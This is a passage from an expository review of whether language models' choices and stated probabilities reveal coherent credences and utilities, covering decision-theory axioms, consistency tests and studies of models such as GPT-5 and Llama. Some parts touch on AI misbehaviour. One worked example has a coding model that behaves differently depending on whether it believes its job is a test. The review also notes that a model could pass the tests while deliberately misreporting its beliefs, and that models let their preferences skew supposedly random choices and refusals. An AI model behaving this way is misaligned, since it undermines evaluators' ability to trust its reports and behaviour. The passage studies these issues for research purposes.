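The Dutch book is not an obstacle if we use a theorem that doesn't require coherent credences. Elliott's theorem, for example, can represent an agent with credences of 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in "A or B". It does require the credences in A and not-A to add up to 1, and in Goldstein's example they do, because hypothesis 1 gives the most likely answer to both questions. The money pump is a more serious problem, because the theorems of Elliott, Neth, and Blume and colleagues all require transitive preferences, at least between bets, so none of them can represent a model that really has cyclic preferences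 over the relevant options.

### Training models to obey the axioms

To calculate the training penalty that Andrews proposes, an experimenter would generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers and measure how far they are from satisfying the axioms of a representation theorem. The experimenter would not need to know the right answers, and different wordings of the same problem would count as the same problem.

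For stated probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. For choices of goods, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a model with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so each choice implies that it prefers the basket it bought. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit can explain both purchases. The efficiency score here is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that would have cost more than 80% of the budget. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on simple problems of this kind.

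A third test, based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers beliefs and utilities together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. Assume also that extra dollars never become more valuable to the model as it gets richer. If it buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. If it buys more dry tickets when the prices are equal, it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. No single credence in rain fits both choices. Echenique and Saito's axiom rules out all such conflicts, including ones spread over many choices. It is satisfied exactly when the choices can be explained by some credences and some utility function that meets the assumption about extra dollars. Andrews found no study that applied this test or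 a similar one to language models.

A model trained to pass all these tests could do so by following a crude rule, such as maximising dollars under fixed odds, and use that rule only when a prompt resembles an economics experiment. The credences and utilities inferred from the tests would support a claim about the model's attitudes only if they also predicted behaviour that the training had not made consistent.

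### Whether preferences predict other behaviour

Researchers have begun to look for this kind of prediction in models without such training. *Utility Engineering* asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences can motivate a model to work harder. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model ranked highly, and the other named one that it ranked low. Other language models then judged the entries without seeing the promises.

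| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than smaller ones, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. Direct appeals did improve the work, so the models were able to do better and the judges were able to detect it.

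An expected utility maximiser could still behave this way if it didn't believe the promise. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional, or that extra effort won't affect the result, has no reason to work harder for an outcome it values. Models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, which suggests that they don't simply ignore the promises. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and this training could affect their writing whether or not they think the prize is real. The experiment therefore tests beliefs and desires together, as choices between gambles do.

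Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted only some of their behaviour. Without being told to act on their preferences, all five models gave donation advice that matched them and refused requests more often when the requests concerned entities they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. They found no effect on complex agentic tasks.

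Preferences can also influence choices when they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated strongly with how often it picked each activity (0.82). When the model could use a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided how the time would determine its pick only after reading it. With a simulated coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

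Betley and colleagues can't rule out that the models were picking what they thought best for the friends, though the models' own ratings usually predicted the picks better than their judgements of the friends' welfare did. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This result conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's. The difference may mean that incentives matter more when the outcome is part of the task than when a sponsor promises it afterwards.

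A model's choices in one kind of task may not predict its choices in another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the values 25 models attributed to themselves poorly predicted the advice they gave in realistic situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to standard one-off questions implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their moves in strategic games did.

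None of these failures violates an axiom, because the theorems are about preferences between options, not effort. But the failures matter for the claim that the fitted utilities are the model's desires. So far, models' choices and recommendations support that claim better than how hard they work does.

### Which axioms remain untested

Researchers have mostly tested axioms about outcomes or about lotteries with stated odds. The axioms that let us separate beliefs from desires appear to be almost entirely untested.

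| Condition | Theorems that use it | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | All | Many tests; cycles are rare among varied outcomes, but small improvements can produce reversals |
| Completeness | Most | Mainly forced choices, which can hide gaps |
| Independence and continuity | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Tests with stated odds |
| Sure-thing principle | Savage | Indirect evidence from ambiguity aversion |
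| The prize doesn't affect which event the agent would rather bet on | Savage, Neth | None known |
| Adding the same winning event to two bets doesn't change which is better | Neth | None known for bets; stated probabilities often break the corresponding law |
| Comparisons of utility differences are transitive | Ramsey, Elliott | None known using even-odds gambles |
| Every pair of prizes gives the same credence | Ramsey, Elliott | None known |
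| Cancellation | Blume and colleagues, Bjorndahl and Halpern | No direct test; framing effects violate it if equivalent descriptions count as the same option |

The axioms that require infinitely many events or outcomes can't be tested with a finite set of prompts, but some of the others would be easy to test. To check whether the prize affects a model's bets, an experimenter could ask the model which of two events it would rather bet on for $10, then repeat the question with $1,000 or a week's holiday as the prize. Checking that every pair of prizes gives the same credence is harder, because position bias interferes with the even-odds gambles used to measure the prizes' utilities.

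## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Researchers can ask a model for a probability instead of deriving it from the model's choices. They record the model's decision about the same case in a separate conversation and check whether one agent could have produced both the probability and the decision. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a revised version of *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out when one agent could have produced both.

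Economists who ask people for probabilities often pay them by a rule under which honest answers earn the most on average. This works only if the subjects want money. Yamin and colleagues think any specific assumption about a model's utilities would be hard to justify, so they assume almost nothing about them.

### Perturbed utility maximisers

A strict expected utility maximiser with a uniquely best option always picks it. Language models vary their answers, so Yamin and colleagues use a broader class of agents. A *perturbed utility maximiser* behaves as if it assigned a probability q(a) to each action a so as to maximise

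Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility by the agent's own credences. C is a cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. It must be strictly convex, which means that an average of two different sets of choice probabilities always costs less than the average of their two costs. This generally leads the agent to spread its choices over several actions.

If C(q) is Σ q(a) × log q(a), the best choice probabilities follow the *softmax* formula, which also turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. Here, expected utilities replace the scores and the temperature is 1. With two actions, this is the logit rule. If their expected utilities are 1 and 0, always taking the better action gives a total of 1, since C is then 0. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, because C is negative when choices are spread out. The agent gets the highest possible total,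 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, by taking the better action 73% of the time.

Other choices of C describe other kinds of agent. Every random utility model is a special case of perturbed utility maximisation. C can also measure how far the agent departs from a default behaviour, which resembles post-training methods that reward a model's answers but penalise large changes from its earlier behaviour.

The definition assumes that utility does not depend on the particular case the agent observes. In a medical example, utility may depend on what the agent does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on details such as the patient's age or test results. Without this restriction, we could rationalise any behaviour by saying that in each case the agent assigns a utility of 1 to whatever it did and 0 to everything else. Its decisions would then maximise utility even if it had no beliefs about illness.

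The restriction does exclude some reasonable agents. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for both 40-year-old and 80-year-old patients, although 20% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones are ill. It diagnoses illness more readily in the older patients, but only because it treats missing an illness as worse in them. Its diagnoses will still be correlated with illness among patients with the same stated probability. An observer can't distinguish this model from one that believes the older patients are at greater risk. Yamin and colleagues choose to treat any such correlation as part of the agent's beliefs.

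### Whether the stated probability leaves anything out

If a stated probability is the agent's real credence, then once we know that probability, the agent's decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. We can call this condition *sufficiency*.

By definition, expected utilities depend on the case only through the agent's credence, and the choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities. Two patients for whom the agent has the same credence therefore have the same chance of receiving each diagnosis, and any remaining randomness in the agent's choice does not depend on who is ill.

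Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. Of the 100 patients, 30 turn out to be ill.

| | Ill among the 40 diagnosed as ill | Ill among the 60 diagnosed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency holds | 12 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| Sufficiency fails | 24 (60%) | 6 (10%) |

In the bottom row, the model's decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones even though it gave them all the same probability. It must have used information that the stated probability left out. No utilities or cost C can reconcile these decisions with a credence of 0.3 for every patient. Ordinary attitudes to risk can't explain them either. Yamin and colleagues show that sufficiency also holds for agents that dislike losses or give too much weight to small probabilities, as long as they evaluate actions using only their credences.

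Passing this test proves little by itself. A model that states random probabilities and makes random decisions will pass, since its decisions contain no information about illness. A model that always refuses to give a diagnosis will also pass. So would a model that assigned each patient a different number as an arbitrary code, because the number would already identify the patient and the decision could add no further information.

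### Whether decisions follow the stated probability

We therefore also need to check that the model's decisions change with its stated probabilities in a way that some utilities could explain. The general condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. Each belief has its own choice probabilities and its own expected utilities for the actions. If we take several beliefs and pass the choice probabilities around in a circle, so that each belief gets its neighbour's, the total expected utility must not rise. Otherwise, the agent could have done better just by reassigning its own responses among the beliefs.

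The condition is simpler when there are only two states, such as ill and well. For each action a, let d(a) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Cyclic monotonicity then requires that

Σ q(a) × d(a)

never falls as the probability of illness rises. In other words, the agent must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

Suppose a model loses 1 unit of utility for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness, and 0.5 for deferring, whether or not the patient is ill. Then d is 1 for diagnosing illness, −4 for diagnosing health and 0 for deferring.

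| Stated probability of illness | Diagnoses illness | Defers | Diagnoses health | Σ q(a) × d(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 80% | −3.2 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 60% | 20% | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 |

The sum rises throughout, so the model passes. Deferral becomes more common and then less common, which is why we can't require the frequency of every action to move in one direction.

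An observer doesn't know a model's utilities, so the model fails only if no utilities would make its choices consistent with its stated probabilities. With only two possible diagnoses, a model would fail if it diagnosed illness in 10% of cases when it stated a 0.1 probability of illness, 60% at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7. No utilities could justify diagnosing illness more often and then less often as its probability rose. But a model that diagnosed illness less and less often as the probability rose would pass, because we could assign it utilities that favor wrong diagnoses.

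### What passing both tests proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that a perturbed utility maximiser with the stated probabilities as its credences could produce the observed pattern of probabilities, decisions and outcomes if and only if sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity both hold. The proof that these two conditions are enough requires C to be convex, but not necessarily strictly convex. No other test of the same data could therefore be more demanding without further assumptions about utility.

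Passing the test shows that the stated probabilities could be the model's credences, but not that they are. It is an existence result, like a representation theorem without a uniqueness condition. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

When there are two states, both tests depend only on the order of the stated probabilities. Suppose a model states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three groups of patients, but the credences that guide its decisions are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The stated probabilities sort the patients into the same groups, in the same order, as the credences do, so if the model passes with its real credences, it also passes with the exaggerated ones. Passing can therefore confirm that a model considers one patient more at risk than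 another, but not how much more.

### Diagnoses by four models

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used two real datasets, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two probability networks about fever and crying in children that a paediatrics expert had built. For each dataset and network, they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times.

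In one conversation, the model was given a description such as "is male, is in the 50–69 age group" and some test results, and stated the probability of the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. The researchers combined these answers into three actions: diagnosing the condition, diagnosing its absence and deferring.

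Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, and another that also used the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the average squared error on new cases.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
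| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

In the earlier example where sufficiency failed, predicting a 30% risk for all 100 patients gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 60% for those diagnosed as ill and 10% for the others gives 0.15, which is 29% less. Llama's stated probabilities for diabetes left out information that would have reduced the error by about the same percentage.

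Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but the discrepancies vary widely between settings. DeepSeek-R1's decisions about heart disease contained much information that its stated probabilities lacked. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did nearly as badly on heart disease. It had a perfect result for diabetes, but possibly only because it gave almost every patient the same answer.

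Noise in the stated probabilities could explain part of the problem. When GPT-5 with high reasoning stated a probability for the same patient several times, its answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If a model has a steady credence but its reports vary around it, its decision will contain information that any single report lacks. The model would then fail the test even if its answers didn't systematically leave out a belief.

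Recalibration can't solve the problem, because adjusting the scale doesn't separate patients to whom the model gave the same probability. Sufficiency still failed in every case after recalibration to match actual rates of illness.

The models did better on monotonicity. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and looked for utilities that would make the sum above rise from each group to the next. They found clear evidence of a strict rise in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with a sum that never fell but didn't always rise. Only Llama clearly violated the condition, on fever. Llama also had the strongest rise, on crying, where its stated probabilities badly failed the sufficiency test. A model's decisions can therefore follow its stated probabilities closely while also depending on something else.

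Llama's stated probabilities changed by about 22 percentage points when it was told they would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest answers. The other models' probabilities changed by about as much as they normally vary between runs. The researchers also tested whether the models followed the law of total probability, which requires the probability of a condition to equal the average of its probabilities with and without a further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. All the models typically broke this law by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. The models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities were not necessarily the most coherent. A model may thus act on probabilities that violate the laws of probability, as Elliott's theorem allows.

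### Inferring utilities from stated probabilities

If we take a model's stated probabilities to be its credences, we can work out its utilities from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), using the same four models and medical settings. They assumed that each model follows the logit rule and assigns a separate disutility to false alarms, missed illnesses and deferring. They then found the disutilities that made each model's decisions most probable.

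In the earlier example, the cost was 1 for wrongly diagnosing illness, 4 for wrongly diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 4p for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring. Without noise, the model would diagnose health when p is below 0.125, diagnose illness when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. Under the logit rule, it would defer only 43% of the time at p = 0.3. If all three costs were ten times as large, the cut-offs would be the same, but the model would defer 88% of the time at that probability. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how noisy the decisions are, and only their ratios show how the model weighs one error against another.

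The researchers measured the fit by the share of decisions that were best given the stated probabilities and a set of costs. They compared the inferred costs with those the models stated, both for a condition in general and for individual patients. They also repeated the inference with the model's stated probability added to the decision prompt.

| Model | Inferred costs | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Inferred costs, with probability in prompt |
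|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

The models' stated costs predicted their decisions poorly. Every model stated a higher cost for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. But the comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used for scoring. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model used. A model could answer sincerely and still not act on its answer.

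A high score doesn't always mean that a model weighs probabilities against costs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% for diabetes with inferred costs and 0% with the costs it stated in general. The researchers note that models almost always deferred in some settings. We can explain that behavior with any credences by assuming that deferring has almost no cost for the model.

The last column shows that models act much more consistently on a probability when the prompt includes it. They also deferred less, which raised the inferred cost of deferral. This is a problem for attribution, since reminding an agent of its own credence shouldn't change its utilities. Perhaps the models used something other than the stated probability when the prompt left it out, or perhaps they took its inclusion as a hint to give a diagnosis.

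The researchers found the same problem when they tried to change one component at a time. When they told models which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved towards the instructed ones but often stopped short or went too far. The benefit of these instructions had a correlation of 0.56 with the benefit that would result from changing only the costs. When the researchers instead supplied accurate probabilities, the correlation with the benefit of changing only the credences was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they also allowed the costs to change, but this calculation used costs inferred from the same decisions whose benefits it was meant to predict.

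Since the method relies on stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in them would distort the inferred costs. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Using the average of five stated probabilities instead of one changed it by less than 2%. Stating the costs in the prompt that asked for a probability changed the probabilities more, especially Llama's, but the inferred costs stayed similar for the other models.

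These checks show that random errors matter little, but they can't detect a consistent distortion. Suppose a model switches its diagnosis from healthy to ill when its stated probability of illness reaches 0.2. We would infer that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But if its credence at that point is really 0.5, it treats the two errors as equally bad. Averaging more of its answers would not reveal the mistake.

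### Bets against stated probabilities

Researchers can tell a model which utilities to use instead of inferring them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In separate prompts, they let the models bet up to $100 on each event at the odds implied by the site's forecasts, and told them to maximise a utility function that was either linear or logarithmic in money.

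Under either utility function, a model should bet on an event if it considers the event more likely than the market does, and against it if less likely. No model chose the right side, judged by its own stated probabilities, more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been.

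Six of the seven models could do a simple version of the task. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, these six always chose the right side. But a fair coin can't reveal whether a model just backs the outcome it expects, because neither outcome is more likely. Such a model would make a mistake if it thought an event was 60% likely and the market price implied 75%. It should bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen.

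Seeing the market price wouldn't justify most of the reversals. The price is evidence, so a model might reasonably move its probability towards it, but a model that moves from 60% part of the way towards a price of 75% should still bet against the event. The models also mostly chose the same sides under both utility functions, with a correlation of about 0.9. Their bets therefore seem to follow some stable pattern, and possibly a stable credence, that differs from the probabilities they state.

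Pal and colleagues found a weaker version of the problem in a trivia test. Models could search for the answer, and most searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some models. Across all the experiments, the models whose confidence best matched their accuracy were barely more likely than the others to act on it (an average correlation of 0.17). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering questions when the penalty for errors made it better to abstain.

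Newer models do much better. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms. For example, they told a model to act if the probability of an event was above one third, told it that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 otherwise. An expected utility maximiser that values every point equally would use the same cut-off in all three. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to act when the decision was a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown.

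Their results also suggest a more charitable reading of some inconsistent bets. A model that states 60% and refuses a bet at 2 to 1 may have a stable degree of belief but require more confidence for bets than for other decisions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. For the best models, predictions from one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance success of predictions from all of a model's other answers.

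However, the probability a model states in one conversation may not be the credence behind its decision in another. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning preceded them. Answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning. Collecting the probability and the decision in separate conversations keeps one from influencing the other, but it can make a model look inconsistent when it has only reached different conclusions in the two conversations.

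## What choices leave undetermined

Even if a language model's choices obeyed every axiom and we could observe as many of them as we liked, more than one set of credences and utilities could fit them. Zynda's rescaled degrees of belief are one example, but they require an unusual decision rule. Other sets are consistent with ordinary expected utility, and some of these would still fit however many more choices we observed.

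### Likely states and important states

Savage's uniqueness result assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the expected utility of an option f is

EU(f) = Σ Cr(s) × U_s(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome that f yields in state s, and U_s is the agent's utility for outcomes in that state. Now take any other credences Cr* that give each state a probability above zero, and define new utilities:

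U*_s = (Cr(s) / Cr*(s)) × U_s

In every state, Cr*(s) × U*_s equals Cr(s) × U_s, so each option's expected utility is unchanged. For the same reason, Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem does not determine credences.

Suppose a model that writes code doesn't know whether its current job is real or a test. It can ask for permission before each step or work without asking. Testers approve only if it asks, while real users are in a hurry and approve only if it doesn't. The model asks. If disapproval always has a utility of 0, both of the following descriptions fit this choice.

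| | Cares more about tests | Expects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the job is a test | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Credence that the job is real | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Utility of approval in a test | 9 | 5 |
| Utility of approval in a real job | 1 | 5 |
| Expected utility of asking | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Expected utility of not asking | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

The formula gives the utilities in the last column, since 9 × 0.5/0.9 = 5 and 1 × 0.5/0.1 = 5. Any other option whose outcome depends on whether the job is a test also has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so we can't find out which description is right by offering the model more such options.

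The model's response to new evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose the model notices something that it considers four times as likely in a real job as in a test. Under both descriptions, a test now carries 9/4 as much weight in its decision as a real job, so both predict that the model will still ask for permission.

We can tell the two descriptions apart if we can set the model's credence ourselves. If we convinced it that half of such jobs are tests, the model that cares more about tests would keep asking, and the model that had expected a test would become indifferent. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) reviews several proposals that rely on choices under supposed probabilities, and objects that hypothetical choices make them cumbersome. Hypothetical questions are easy to ask a language model, but we would have to know that the model had adopted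 the probability we gave it.

Savage's theorem would assign this model a credence of 0.9, because that description gives approval the same utility in both states. Checking the axioms can't reveal a mistake here. They require the model to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and it always prefers approval to disapproval. Tsakas blames much of the confusion about this problem on the similarity between state-independent preferences and state-independent utilities. Choices can test only the preferences. Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he would live with it until something better came along.

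The convention is harmless for predicting choices among the same kinds of options, but it is risky if we use the credence for anything else, such as judging whether a model has an accurate view of its own situation.

### Measuring a belief by proxy

In an example from Tsakas, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the insurance, she would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence that he will recover is 0.9. But she may value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her, in which case her credence is lower. Tsakas's remedy is to measure beliefs about something else first.

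Now suppose she learns that he is part of a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers should therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. The same goes for bets that count only if he stays paralysed. Suppose these credences are 0.8 and 0.4. If r is her overall credence in recovery, then

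0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. Multiplying gives her credence in each combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo has no effect on his chances, so her credence that he would recover without the trial is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Her indifference about the insurance then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would have put her credence at 0.9 instead of 0.1.

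The trial is a *proxy* for the husband's recovery. A proxy has to meet four conditions:

- The agent has no stake in the proxy once the original question is settled.
- Some result of the proxy, such as the placebo, leaves the agent's original credence unchanged.
- The proxy has a known probability, and the agent accepts it.
- The agent's credences about the proxy differ enough from state to state to give a single solution.

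If the first condition holds, we can use choices to test the last. Choices can sometimes refute the other three but never verify them. For example, the wife would care about the drug if it had side effects. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, which also replace an implausible assumption with one easier to defend.

We might tell the permission-asking model that an automatic label has marked its job as a test, and that the label is equally likely to come from an accurate classifier or a random generator. We could then offer it bets on where the label came from, some that count only if the job is a test and others only if it is real. The weak point is the second condition, that a label from a random generator should not change the model's credence that the job is a test, because a strange story about labels may itself make the model suspect one.

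### Jeffrey's joint transformation

Jeffrey's theory has no separate states and outcomes, so the rescaling above doesn't apply to it directly. It has a different ambiguity. Elliott notes that the pairs of credence and utility functions that fit an agent's preferences in Jeffrey's theory are related by a *fractional linear transformation*. If we choose the utility scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0, we can write the transformation as

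Cr*(P) = Cr(P) × (1 + c × U(P))

U*(P) = U(P) / (1 + c × U(P))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + c × U(P) above zero for every proposition. (We can also change the unit of utility, as always.)

Suppose an applicant will receive an offer, a place on the waiting list or a rejection. The table uses c = 0.5.

| News | Cr | U | Cr* | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
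| Offer or waiting list | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Waiting list | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Offer or rejection | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Waiting list or rejection | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Rejection | 0.30 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

Both utility functions rank the six pieces of news in the same order, and both follow Jeffrey's formula. With Cr*, for example, the utility of "offer or waiting list" is (0.45 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0) / 0.85, or about 0.35. Yet the waiting list is more likely than an offer according to Cr and less likely according to Cr*. If no possible news is better than an offer or worse than a rejection, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and her credence in an offer can be anything between 0 and 0.6.

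This freedom is more limited than the freedom to rescale credences state by state. Any allowed change multiplies the credences of propositions with the same utility by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. For example, the waiting list and "offer or rejection" both have a utility of 0, and their credences stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

Asking her about more propositions restricts c only if their values are more extreme. If she thought an offer might come with a salary so large that its utility was 10, and a rejection with consequences so bad that their utility was −10, then c would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and her credence in an offer between 0.27 and 0.33. Her credences would be unique only if her utilities had no upper or lower limit. In 2007, Bradley proved a related theorem that gives unique credences and utilities, using preferences about conditional propositions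 such as "if I get an offer, it will be from York".

### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey all assume a decision rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can learn about an agent's goals without knowing its rule. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

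An assistant might buy the cheaper of two train tickets every day except Friday, when it buys the more expensive one. At least five explanations fit these choices equally well, including the one we would probably give, that it wants to save money and has a fault.

| What the assistant wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To save money | Picks the best option, but picks the worst on Fridays |
| To waste money | Picks the worst option, but picks the best on Fridays |
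| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what it does | Picks the best option |
| To avoid doing exactly what it does | Picks the worst option |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the behaviour. Such a planner can simply ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever an observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

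More data can't help an observer who already knows everything the agent would do. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this limit with two milder problems in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. First, reward functions, like utilities, have no fixed zero or unit, which is harmless. Second, several reward functions may make the same behaviour best in one environment, but we can often tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in other environments.

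When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the sensible one. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour let us compute it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that program produces any of the last three explanations in the table, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that the assistant wants to waste money is also about as simple as the explanation that it wants to save money, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

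They also conjecture that the explanation we would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human goals would have to specify the size of every such bias. It would also have to decide what counts as a bias, which people disagree about, for instance over the Allais choices. This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument because it rests on the failure of past attempts and on intuitions about complexity. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, since even if the reasonable explanation were as simple as its rivals, simplicity would give us no grounds for choosing it over them.

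One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language. In a language with a single symbol for "wants to save money but has a fault on Fridays", that explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, as they do in any ordinary programming language. Someone could design a language to favour the sensible explanation, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

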